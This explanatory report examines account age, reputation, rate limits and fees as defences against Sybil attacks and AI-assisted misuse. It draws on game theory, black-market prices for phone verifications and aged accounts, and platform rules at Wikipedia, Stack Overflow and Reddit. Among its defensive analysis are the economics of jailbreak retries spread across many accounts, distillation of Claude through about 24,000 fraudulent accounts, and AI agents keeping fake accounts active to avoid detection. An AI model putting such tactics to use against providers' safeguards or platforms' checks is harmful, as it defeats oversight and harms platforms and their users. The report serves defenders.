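# Account age, reputation and rate limits as defences against automated, AI-assisted misuse

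## Disposable accounts and the three defences against them

Most online platforms trust new accounts less than old ones. A forum may stop newcomers from posting links, an auction site may make them wait longer for their goods, and an AI provider may limit their use until they have paid a few bills. Such rules draw on three things. *Account age* is the time since someone opened the account or, on paid services, since its first payment. *Reputation* is a record of past conduct that a platform or its users rely on to decide what an account may do. A *rate limit* is a maximum number of actions in a given period. Platforms developed these rules to counter human spammers and cheats, and now also need them against people who use AI to run thousands of accounts.

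The rules exist because a person whose account is banned can open another. A *disposable account* is one that its owner loses little by abandoning once a platform bans or distrusts it. The problem is older than social media. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a 1998 newspaper story about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. The group found out and expelled her. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her, and then another, where she was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS.

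Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the same tactic on a large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an active legitimate customer might reach in a few weeks. The laboratories used resellers that replaced each account as Anthropic banned it, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

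### The Sybil attack

In a *Sybil attack*, one actor poses as many by controlling many accounts. The name alludes to F. R. Schreiber's *Sybil* (1973), a book about a woman with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is the standard analysis. It concerns peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single bad machine can lose it. If one actor is posing as all of those strangers, that actor can still lose every copy. Douceur therefore distinguishes the *entity*, the actual participant, from the *identity*, which is all that the rest of the network can see.

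A participant can try to learn whether two identities belong to different entities by asking a trusted agency, running its own tests, or relying on what others report. Douceur's paper consists mostly of short proofs that the last two methods fail.

Tests can show directly that two identities are separate only by requiring them to do something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. But participants have unequal computing power. An attacker with ρ times as much as the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, and making the puzzle harder excludes weak participants before it hinders strong ones. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzle for one identity and then reuse the same machine for the next, without limit.

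Vouching does no better. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who has got q identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with few resources can present a different identity to each group of q participants. With 1,000 honest participants and a requirement of 10 vouchers, the attacker can create 100 false identities, each with genuine endorsements.

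Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and all run their identity tests at the same moment, conditions that no large system meets. The authority may be implicit. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet address relies on the organisations that assign addresses, and it loses its protection if they start assigning them more freely.

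A social network or a model provider has a central operator, which lets it escape this result only in part. The operator decides who gets an account, but it cannot see which accounts share an owner and has to rely on a government, a phone company or a card issuer for that information. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach with the potential to eliminate the attack, but adds that someone has to check each applicant's uniqueness by hand or in person, which is slow and costly at scale.

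Most platforms ask each account for just one scarce thing, typically a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Amortization* that this deters abuse only if every account must supply its own. One number can often verify several accounts. They cite an earlier study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts were linked to phone numbers used for five or more accounts.

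### What each defence does

Account age, reputation and rate limits make each additional account less valuable to an attacker, but they don't identify who is behind it.

An age requirement makes new accounts wait. Suppose a platform withholds some permission for 30 days and bans ten of an attacker's mature accounts a day. To keep replacing them, the attacker must always have 300 open, undetected accounts waiting to mature. That is a real burden, but a weaker one than it looks, because accounts age in parallel and ten thousand mature in the same 30 days as one. In the terms of Maleki and colleagues, time is a resource that any number of accounts can share.

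A good reputation deters misuse because the account's owner could lose it. A seller with five years of good reviews cannot replace them by registering again. A bad reputation is easy to escape by opening a new account, so platforms do better to reward good records than to rely on marking bad ones. A good reputation deters misuse only as long as it is worth more to its owner than what they could gain by sacrificing it. Reputations can also be faked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that registers many identities which then endorse it. A system that counts endorsements cannot detect their common source unless each identity is tied to the person it acts for.

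A rate limit caps how much abuse an account can commit before the platform detects it. If an account can send r messages a day and the platform takes T days to notice abuse, the account can send at most r × T abusive messages in that time. At 50 messages a day and four days, that is 200 messages. The limit works even when the platform does not suspect abuse, but an attacker with n accounts can send n × r × T messages. Anthropic saw synchronized traffic from one laboratory's accounts, which shared payment methods, and interpreted this as load balancing across accounts.

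*Graduated trust* combines the three defences by raising an account's permissions and limits as it gains age, reputation, payments or verification. A new account starts under tight limits, so it can do little harm while the platform knows nothing about it. An account with a long, good record is allowed to do more, so its owner loses more if the platform bans it.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a reputation system for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together. Every new identity starts in the lowest tier, where its vote carries a small minimum weight, and rises only through contributions that established reviewers rate well. A group of m new identities therefore has only m times the minimum weight. But a program can create thousands of identities for almost nothing, and enough of them can outvote the established members. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges this weakness and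 calls for rate limits alongside the tiers.

### Why newcomers pay dues

All of these schemes treat honest newcomers badly because of what others might do. Friedman and Resnick proved that this is mostly unavoidable as long as new names are free.

The model is a community of M players. In each period, they play one round of the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both defect, both get nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Anyone can look up the whole history of any name, but a player can freely swap names and then looks exactly like a genuine newcomer.

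With fixed names, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except a player who broke this rule in the previous round. With free names this fails, because a player can defect, gain the extra 1, and return under a new name to players who will cooperate with her again. In theory, the threat that everyone will defect forever after a single defection can still sustain cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore add a small probability ε that a player does the opposite of what she intended, through a mistyped key or a dropped connection. In a large community someone makes such a mistake in almost every round, and under this threat the first mistake ends cooperation permanently. A few malicious players have much the same effect.

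The convention that survives is called paying your dues. Veterans cooperate with each other, as do newcomers. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates, while the veteran defects in a fraction q of rounds. If a player breaks the convention, others defect against her until she starts again as a newcomer.

The dues need to be just large enough to make betrayal pointless. Defecting gains a player 1 now. The cost comes in the next round, if she is still there, which has probability 1 − α. Back among the newcomers, she meets a veteran with probability of about 1 − α, and in a dues-paying round loses 2 (she gets −1 instead of 1). Or she meets another newcomer, with probability α, and loses the 1 extra she would have collected as a veteran. Her expected loss is (1 − α) × q × (2 − α), and setting that equal to 1 gives

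q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If players stay ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and q is about 0.58. Each time a veteran takes dues from a newcomer, the pair gets 1 in total instead of 2. Given how often veterans meet newcomers, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 here, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Each player loses roughly half a unit over a lifetime.

The theorem is that no equilibrium does appreciably better. For α below 0.3 and any average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff once mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough relative to them. The proof rests on two observations. First, in a large community one player's defection goes unnoticed among the accidental ones, so the community cannot base its treatment of the next round's newcomers on whether she defected. It must therefore always make veterans better off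 than newcomers, by enough to stop people from cheating and coming back as newcomers. Second, the least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to take from newcomers, because then someone gets part of what the newcomer loses.

Friedman and Resnick note that a slow start, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a record, is less efficient than dues that veterans collect. Online platforms' waiting periods and low starting limits are slow starts, and nobody gains what newcomers give up. Traders of playing cards on early internet forums came closer to the dues model, because the person without a reputation had to mail his card first and risk getting nothing back.

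In the model, a betrayal is worth exactly 1, while a real fraud may be worth hundreds of times an ordinary exchange, and dues large enough to match it would drive everyone away. Rate limits support reputation here by reducing what one betrayal can earn, so smaller dues are enough. The theorem also depends on new names being free, so an entry fee, or a system that issues one identifier per person, would change the result.

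### What AI changes

Much of the reputation on platforms has been earned through effort, such as sensible posts, helpful reviews and small corrections to somebody's code. Platforms treated this effort as evidence of good faith because few abusers would bother. Language models now produce convincing text and working code cheaply, and an agent, a model that operates software by itself, can maintain an account for months. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that platforms will move from friction, which agents can automate away, to verification that agents cannot pass.

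According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a New York Times report that ChinaTechNews republished, campaigns linked to Iran, China and two Israeli companies used hundreds of AI agents that opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok on their own. One campaign created thousands of accounts. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers. However, US officials and researchers called the campaigns crude, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

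There is some evidence against a flood of fake accounts. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, tracked covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Their number stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and their posting volume halved. The operators were reviving old accounts for new campaigns, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. This makes account age less useful as a signal, and also weakens any detector that looks for frantic posting. The study is little evidence about disposable accounts, though, because it left out burner accounts that push a single narrative. X's own figures are far higher. In August 2026, TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported about 200,000 accounts in one network.

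Honest people also use agents, so platforms can't treat automation alone as proof of misuse. In the Moscow city news agency's *ИИ-агенты могут регистрировать аккаунты на людей без их согласия* (2026) ("AI agents can register accounts in people's names without their consent"), Ruslan Rashitkhanov, a legal scholar at Moscow's Kutafin University, says some legitimate services run bots on a person's direct instruction. A platform therefore has to judge the risk of wrongdoing and whether the user wanted the action, he says. These are harder to determine than whether a human is typing.

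AI-assisted abuse can involve accounts at an AI provider or accounts on the platform being attacked. An attacker who misuses a provider's model is its customer, as the laboratories in Anthropic's case were. The provider sees every request and can limit, link or close the accounts that send them. The target platform sees only the finished posts or code and may never learn which model wrote them. One operation can use fraudulent accounts at a provider to supply fake accounts elsewhere. But the influence campaigns in the Times report ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, mostly with the safeguards off. No provider can cut off a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, so in those cases only the target platform's account rules apply.

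## Working out what an account costs an attacker and what it earns

Account rules deter misuse mainly by making it unprofitable, so a platform setting them needs a rough idea of what an account costs an attacker and what it earns before the platform stops it. The platform can estimate the cost from posted prices, because much of the trade in fake accounts takes place in the open.

### The break-even rule

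An account is worth opening if

value per action × actions allowed per day × days before a ban > cost of creating, ageing and running the account.

The left-hand side is the *yield per account*, or what the attacker gains from one account before the platform stops it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Creating an account costs $0.10, and keeping it alive while it ages costs $0.02 a day. The platform allows 20 actions a day, each worth $0.01 to the attacker, so a working account earns $0.20 a day. Running it costs nothing extra.

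If new accounts can act at once, the attacker spends $0.10 per account and breaks even in half a day. If the platform makes every account wait 30 days, ageing adds $0.60, and the attacker then has to use the account for three and a half days to recover the total of $0.70.

| Platform bans the account after | Account earns | Fresh account (cost $0.10) | Aged account (cost $0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
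| 3 days | $0.60 | gains $0.50 | loses $0.10 |
| 6 days | $1.20 | gains $1.10 | gains $0.50 |

The waiting period therefore defeats this attacker only if the platform also catches working accounts within about three days. Waiting adds a fixed sum to the attacker's costs, while each account's earnings are proportional to the rate limit and the time before detection. If the platform takes a month to notice the abuse, the account earns $6 and the $0.60 spent on waiting matters little. Halving the limit to 10 actions a day moves the aged account's break-even point from three and a half days to seven.

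The attacker's gain depends on the average number of days before a ban across all their accounts, so a detector that catches many accounts quickly can look more effective than it is. Suppose the platform bans half of the aged accounts after one day and the other half after eleven. The average is six days, so the attacker still gains $0.50 per account.

The attacker also pays for accounts that the platform catches during the wait. If the platform bans half the accounts on the thirtieth day, each survivor effectively costs $1.40 and takes seven days of use to earn that back.

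Because the rule applies to each account, a gain of $0.50 per account becomes $5,000 over 10,000 accounts, provided the attacker can get enough phone numbers and internet addresses at the same price. A loss of ten cents per account makes the attack not worthwhile at any size for people who want money. A government running an influence campaign may be happy to lose money, and an action is worth whatever the government is willing to pay for it.

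### The price of a phone number

Most large platforms text a code to each new user's phone. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records what it costs to get past this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, December 2025) presented the index in *Science*.

The sellers run banks of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers, and a customer pays to use a number to receive one code. The researchers found 17 such vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers take prices from four vendors at a time and hold others in reserve. Under the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, a vendor qualifies if a program can freely collect its prices and stock, and if its verifications are similar in quality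 to the others'. A script gathers these figures for each combination of country and platform, and the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI.

Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. By platform, the global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. Telegram and WhatsApp were far more expensive, at $0.89 and $1.02.

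High account prices in a country protect its users mainly on platforms that show where an account was registered. Anyone can use a Facebook account registered with a Russian number to post about an American election, and few readers will notice. On a platform like Facebook, an attacker need only pay the price in the cheapest country whose numbers the platform accepts, so Japan's high prices do little to protect Japanese users. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, which reveals the country, so an attacker who wants to pass as a local has to pay the local price.

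Dek and colleagues found that account prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the rise to demand from influence operations. The difference between platforms is consistent with that, but their index records prices, not buyers, and prices would also rise if a messaging service tightened its checks before an election.

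A working account can cost more than its listed price because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the buyer has to pay for failures, a $0.10 verification costs about $0.48 from the first vendor and $0.11 from the second. Anton Dek, one of the lead authors, attributes much of the gap to virtual numbers, which are cheap but often carry data that marks them as business lines, and which many platforms have learned to block. Numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's. Even so, Jon Roozenbeek, another author, told Reuters (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*) that "the costs are absolutely trivial".

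The *Methodology* also gives a rough market price for what the accounts do, citing a NATO-affiliated research centre's finding that €10 buys 200 fake comments or 10,000 fake likes, which is five cents a comment and a tenth of a cent a like. At those rates, an attacker recovers the price of an American phone number after five or six comments, or about 260 likes. A limit of a few comments a day would barely delay an attacker who sells comments, but a limit of 20 likes a day would make one who sells likes wait about two weeks to recover that price, and longer once other costs are included.

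Governments can raise the price of phone verifications where platforms can't. Beckwith's summary, *New index reveals the economics underlying the online manipulation economy* (2025), reports that verifications cost most where SIM cards are expensive or tightly regulated. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts on other people's behalf, but some still operate from Russia and sell numbers from other countries.

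### Buying the whole account

An attacker can also buy ready-made accounts, so that someone else obtains the phone numbers and internet addresses and does the waiting. This trade has existed long enough to show how prices respond to defences.

A mailing-list user asked why Google didn't raise the limits on accounts with a record of good behaviour. Mike Hearn of Google replied, in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor* (2012), that Google already did some of that and treated young accounts more aggressively. He wrote that sellers knew this and sometimes charged more for "aged" accounts, "not that it works".

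For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter (now X) accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with the company's permission. The median price was $0.04 per account. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day, and their prices changed little, which the researchers took as a sign that Twitter was putting little pressure on the sellers.

Accounts that had passed a verification step sold for more. Those with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, against $30 without. Facebook accounts sold for about $0.10 each without phone verification and $0.45 to $1.50 with it. But the merchants took in only an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 from Twitter accounts over a year, while spam and fake-antivirus schemes brought in tens of millions. Accounts were a minor expense for such schemes, so even a several-fold rise in price might not have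 deterred them.

The merchants had held the accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one merchant's median was 323 days. Buyers wanted older accounts because Twitter required much stronger evidence to disable an established account than a new one, to avoid punishing real users. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that stayed dormant after purchase.

Thomas and McCoy's team then helped Twitter suspend 95% of the accounts these merchants had registered, including unsold stock. Twitter had already disabled 90% of the 14,067 accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards. Two weeks later, it had already disabled 54% of a new batch, and prices and delivery times had changed little. The ban destroyed the merchants' stock but did not make new accounts much harder to create.

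*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a study from the following year, shows that prices for Google accounts changed as phone verification failed and recovered. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked 14 merchants and bought 2,217 phone-verified accounts from seven of them, at $85 to $500 per thousand. Google disabled 68% of these within a month. More expensive accounts tended to last longer, so buyers were partly paying for survival.

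During the study, the price of Google accounts dropped by 30–40% after attackers found free internet telephone services that supplied almost unlimited phone numbers and used each number for several accounts. Prices recovered when Google blocked some of these numbers and restricted others to a single account. The researchers recommend watching the black-market price as an early warning, since it can fall before a platform understands which of its checks has failed.

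The trade has grown since, and most of it is in the open. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counts over 38,000 listings on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums. ITPro's *Microsoft just disrupted a cyber crime group behind 750 million fraudulent accounts* reports that Microsoft went to court to seize the websites of one group that had created 750 million Microsoft accounts for sale.

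DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, described shops that were selling online accounts in August 2026 in *SecuritySnack* (2026). One sells a new X account for $9 and an old one for $20. Another charges $30 to $70 for accounts on Amazon's cloud service, and a third lists accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A Chinese-language shop charges about $3.20 for a TikTok account and says some of the accounts it offers have passed real-name checks.

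These are retail prices for one account at a time, which presumably explains why a new X account costs some 90 times as much as the phone verification behind it. Anyone who needs thousands of accounts would buy them wholesale or create them. The prices are also only advertised ones, and buyers may not get exclusive use of the accounts. In the Twitter study, merchants or their other customers logged back into a tenth of the accounts the researchers had bought, and some merchants sold the same accounts twice.

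Still, the old account costs $11 more than the new one. Buyers have paid such premiums for more than a decade, so they probably get something for the money, although Hearn thought otherwise in 2012. At the invented earnings of $0.20 a day, an old account would have to last 55 days longer than a new one to justify the extra cost. Buyers at these prices must either earn more per action or need permissions that new accounts don't have.

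Identity checks raise the cost of an account much further. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reports that complete synthetic identities that can pass banks' checks on new customers now sell for as little as $200. An account earning $0.20 a day would take 1,000 days to recover that. A check that costs this much to pass would stop ordinary spammers, but not someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars through one account. If the same identity works at ten companies, it costs only $20 per company.

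### Why waiting is a weak cost

If a platform accepts each phone number for only one account, an attacker must buy a new number for every account, but can age many accounts during the same month. In the example above, ageing 10,000 accounts together would cost $6,000, all of it for upkeep, so an account that needs no upkeep would cost nothing to age.

For an attacker who plans ahead, the wait also only delays the start of the operation and doesn't reduce its pace. Someone who opens 333 accounts every day gets 333 mature ones every day from the second month onwards. Attackers can avoid the delay by buying aged accounts from a merchant or by taking over an established account, such as that of a maintainer of popular software.

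An age requirement helps the platform most after a mass ban, because without one the attacker could be back at work the next day. Suppose the attacker in the example loses ten accounts a day, each after six days' work, and always has 300 more ageing to replace them. Creating and ageing accounts costs $7 a day and the accounts earn $12, leaving a profit of $5. If the platform bans every account, including the 300 still ageing, the attacker has to spend about $120 rebuilding the queue. The attacker also earns nothing for 30 days, losing the $150 profit the accounts would have made in that time. The ban therefore costs the attacker about $270, or 54 days of profit.

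Bans and waiting periods delay an attacker only if the platform also catches accounts that are still waiting to mature. If it bans only accounts that have already misbehaved, the attacker's other accounts mature on schedule. Twitter's mass suspension cleared out the account merchants' stock because it identified accounts by how the merchants had registered them, including many that had never posted. If Twitter had also withheld a useful permission from new accounts for 30 days, the working accounts that merchants were selling two weeks later would have been of little use to a buyer who needed them immediately.

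Ageing an account also gives the platform time to detect it. An account that sits for a month may share an internet address or a naming pattern with one that the platform bans in the meantime. Dormancy can also be a clue, and DomainTools advises companies to flag accounts that do nothing for a long time and then suddenly send bulk requests or mass messages. Attackers can avoid this by keeping accounts lightly active, which used to require human labour but which an AI agent can now do. The risk of detection during the wait depends on what the platform looks for. Twitter suspended only 8% of dormant accounts when it mostly looked for bad behaviour, which those accounts had not yet shown.

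### Misuse that needs volume, and misuse that needs a few answers

The calculation so far assumes that every action has the same small value, which is a fair description of spam. An attacker who wants to send N messages needs N / (r × T) accounts, where r is the daily limit per account and T is the number of days before a ban. At 20 messages a day and three days, a million messages take about 16,700 accounts. At $0.70 each, the accounts cost about $11,700, while the messages bring in $10,000. Halving the limit doubles the number of accounts and their total cost.

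Mass phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords and bank details, is a business of this kind. *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that three services had enabled over 750 million messages to Microsoft customers since January and had made tens of millions of dollars for their operators. If that money came from the same period, the operators made between about one and thirteen cents per counted message. The true figure is lower because the count leaves out messages to everyone who isn't a Microsoft customer. The estimate also excludes what the criminals using the services stole. Because the operators earn so little per message, small increases in cost per message can matter.

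Training one AI model to copy another also takes a large number of the original's answers, which is why the campaigns against Claude used some 24,000 accounts. Rate limits work against this even if no single request looks wrong, because each account can supply only so many answers.

Other misuse needs only a few answers. A fraudster may want one convincing letter to a company's finance department, and someone planning an attack may want a handful of technical answers. Suppose ten answers are worth $500 to the attacker. A single account can provide all ten within its first day's allowance, so it doesn't matter whether the ban comes after three days or six. Only a lifetime limit below ten answers would stop the attacker getting all ten, and no provider could impose that on honest customers. Making accounts more expensive doesn't help much either, because an attacker who pays $200 for an identity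 still makes a $300 profit.

For this kind of misuse, a ban may stop the next request, but the attacker already has what they came for. The provider therefore has to judge the request before answering it, or reserve the riskiest abilities for customers it has already checked.

Account costs matter if a model usually refuses and the attacker has to keep trying. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past the model's safeguards, and the provider closes an account after ten failed attempts. The attacker would then use about 100 accounts on average. If the answers are worth $500 to the attacker, the attack is worthwhile at $0.70 per account ($70 in total) but not at $200 per account ($20,000). The deterrent disappears if the provider doesn't notice failed attempts, because one account can then make all of them. It also weakens once somebody finds a reliable method, because anyone who learns of it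 can get the same answers with a single account until the provider blocks it.

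## Choosing what earns trust: age, conduct, payment or other people's word

So far this report has treated the cost of an account as a single sum of money, but a platform can choose whether newcomers earn trust by waiting, doing useful work, winning the approval of established users, or paying.

### Age alone

The simplest rule sets only a minimum account age. New accounts in the Reddit community r/unpopularopinion had to wait 24 hours before posting, according to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019).

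Making new accounts wait a day before posting stops people who open an account to post immediately, such as a spammer who lost their previous account an hour ago. It doesn't stop someone who opened a batch of accounts yesterday. Aging accounts takes no skill, because the attacker only has to leave them alone.

A platform that counts unwanted posts before and after it introduces such a wait, with no control group, is likely to overstate the effect. Platforms tend to tighten their rules when abuse is at its worst, and a very bad month is usually followed by a better one whatever anyone does. Suppose unwanted posts fell from 1,000 a week to 300, but would have fallen to 600 anyway because one spam campaign had ended. The rule would then have halved them, although the count shows a fall of 70%. Early counts also make a new rule look more effective than it is, because spammers who did not expect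 it have no day-old accounts ready.

Counting off-topic posts together with spam makes the measure worse, because many off-topic posts come from honest people who posted in the wrong place, and some of them give up if they have to wait a day. A rule that turned away every newcomer would score even better on this measure. A short wait plausibly reduces spam, since much of it depends on speed, but a count of unwanted posts doesn't measure how many useful first posts a forum has lost.

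Restrictions can also be temporary. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, lets a project's owner limit interactions with the project for 24 hours, three days, a week, a month or six months, according to GitHub's *Powerful updates to temporary interaction limits*. There is a case for using age requirements only in emergencies, because a permanent rule gives attackers reason to keep a stock of aged accounts, and a sudden one blocks attackers who have not done so.

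### Age with activity

Wikipedia requires edits as well as account age. According to its user access levels page, an account automatically becomes *autoconfirmed* once it is more than four days old and has made ten edits. At 30 days and 500 edits it becomes *extended confirmed*. *Extended confirmed definition*, a proposal to change the second level, lists the permissions that come with each. Autoconfirmed editors can create articles, which Wikipedia restricted to them after a trial, and can edit about 64,800 pages that are closed to newer accounts. Another 11,400 or so pages require extended confirmation.

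The lower level defends against casual vandals, and the higher one against persistent opponents who run *sockpuppets*, extra accounts that pose as separate people. Wikipedia has also asked more of editors who connect through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, presumably because administrators have less chance of recognising a returning vandal when the address is hidden. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Turn autoconfirmed into a usergroup with autopromotion* gives the autoconfirmation threshold for these editors as 90 days and 100 edits.

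An edit count is easy to inflate, because the software counts a moved comma the same as a new paragraph. In one case on Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* page, an editor lost extended confirmation for "gaming" the requirement. An administrator could restore it once the editor had shown 500 "substantive" edits. That remedy replaces an automatic count with a judgement that somebody has to make by reading the edits.

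Determined abusers also meet the age and edit requirements. In *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment/Archive 115*, an editor dealing with one troubled topic reported that several sockpuppets had already passed 500 edits and 30 days. The editor thought the requirement would remove some short-lived accounts but would not stop the accounts causing most of the disruption, and preferred to block suspicious accounts on anonymous connections until they privately declared their owners.

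The proposal to change the higher level contains unusually good evidence on what the threshold predicts. Administrators block about 13% of all accounts that reach extended confirmation, but more than a third of those that make their 500 edits within the first month and so qualify on day 30. The proposal's other percentages are consistent with this. Of 1,000 extended-confirmed accounts, about 130 are eventually blocked, and 10% of those, or 13, qualified on day 30. Of the 870 that stay unblocked, 2.5%, or about 22, did so. That makes about 35 accounts that qualified on day 30, of which 13, or 37%, are blocked.

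The proposal was to raise the wait from 30 days to 90, which would give other editors two more months to notice the fast accounts. But it would hold up about 22 apparently honest editors to delay 13 bad ones. The other 117 blocked accounts took more than a month to qualify, so a longer wait would delay them less or not at all. Speed looks more useful as a reason to read an account's edits than as grounds for a blanket rule. The true share of sockpuppets is probably higher in both groups, since unrecognised ones are counted as honest.

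### Approval from other users

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users earn reputation points mainly when others vote for their questions and answers. An older list on Meta Stack Exchange, where members of the wider Stack Exchange network discuss how its sites work, gives the thresholds:

| Reputation | What the user may do |
|---|---|
| 10 | Post more than two links, under looser rate limits |
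| 15 | Vote posts up and flag bad ones |
| 50 | Comment on anyone's posts |
| 125 | Vote posts down |
| 500 | Work through queues of posts awaiting review |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | Vote to close and reopen questions |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts and vote to delete questions |

The more damage a permission could do, the more points it takes. The 15-point requirement for upvoting matters most against a Sybil attack, because it stops a thousand new accounts from promoting each other on their first day. Some of them must first earn approval from outside the group. Those few can then raise the rest, much as Douceur's attacker used accepted identities to vouch for new ones, so the site also has to look for suspicious voting. Hacker News, a technology forum, leaves some votes out of its users' totals to prevent abuse and lets users downvote only once they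 have 500 points, according to *Single-Pass, Adaptive Natural Language Filtering* (2017).

X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts, addresses the same problem by assessing the raters. According to its *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a person's ratings can count only after they have made ten. The system gives more influence to people with a good record and filters out contributors whom a diverse set of raters consistently finds unhelpful. A group of accounts that always agree with one another would struggle to look diverse, although an attacker could give each a different rating history.

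Thresholds also have to suit a community's size, because members of a small one cast few votes. New Stack Exchange sites let users vote to close questions at 500 points instead of 3,000. Apache Answer, free software for running similar sites, comes with three preset groups of thresholds. Apache Answer's *Permission* lists the points needed to upvote a question as 1 in a private team, 8 in a young community and 15 in a mature one.

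Reddit's version is looser. Its reputation score, *karma*, is an "integer calculated using upvote data" (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024) that sums up how other users across the site have received someone's contributions. The volunteer moderators of each community decide whether to require a minimum. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) reports that smaller communities may ask for 50 karma and the largest often ask for well over 1,000, and that communities are more likely to set minimums as they grow.

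These thresholds keep out throwaway accounts, but karma earned by posting cat pictures can get someone into a forum on investing. Reddit has also paid some users for karma. In 2024 the company wrote on its announcement forum for moderators that it had seen no increase in karma farming in the six months since payments began. That statement covers only farming for the money, not collecting karma to meet communities' minimums.

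There is some indirect evidence that karma and age minimums remove legitimate posts. In 2024 Reddit introduced a Reputation Filter, which combines karma with other signals, such as account verification, to identify likely spammers. The Reddit employee enthusiastic-potato wrote in *Introducing the Reputation Filter, plus insights from our safety research* that moderators reverse its removals less often than those made under karma and age limits. That suggests the simple limits more often remove posts that moderators would have kept. But the announcement gives no figures, and moderators can reverse only the removals they look at. A newcomer whose first post is removed may leave instead of asking for a review.

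By August 2026 Reddit wanted communities to depend less on account age and karma. Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026) reports that Reddit called them "invisible barriers" for new users and was expanding a test of Rules Hub, a set of AI tools that enforce a community's rules, in about 700 communities. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) explains that language models will eventually take over enforcement from AutoModerator, the older program that moderators set up with keywords and minimum requirements. Reddit will keep karma. Stuff (2026) objects that the plan works only if the AI moderator judges every post fairly.

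Judging the post instead of the author is kinder to newcomers and catches old accounts that turn to spam. It is weaker against a campaign whose posts are each harmless alone but do damage because a thousand accounts post at once. Reddit does not rely on Rules Hub alone against such campaigns. The Deep Dive's *Anonymity Stays But Verification Gets Tougher On Reddit* reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day for malicious automation and spam, and may ask accounts that behave like bots to prove that a human runs them, preferably without Reddit learning who it is.

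### Payment

A platform can also charge for accounts. MetaFilter, a long-running discussion site, introduced a one-off $5 fee for new members in 2004. If each account earned an attacker $0.20 a day, the invented figure used earlier, it would take 25 days to recover that fee. Ten thousand accounts would cost $50,000, whether the attacker opened them one at a time or all at once.

Money is hard to farm, but fraudsters can pay with stolen cards. Each account then costs them the price of the card details, and the platform may have to refund the real cardholders. A fee is also a poor measure of good faith, because five dollars is little to a spammer with a profitable scheme but a lot to a student in a poor country who wants to ask one question.

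A refundable deposit is gentler in principle. The platform returns it after a few months of good conduct and keeps it if it bans the account, so honest members lose only the use of the money for a while. But people must trust the platform to ban fairly, since it gains from every ban.

### When the attacker has capable AI

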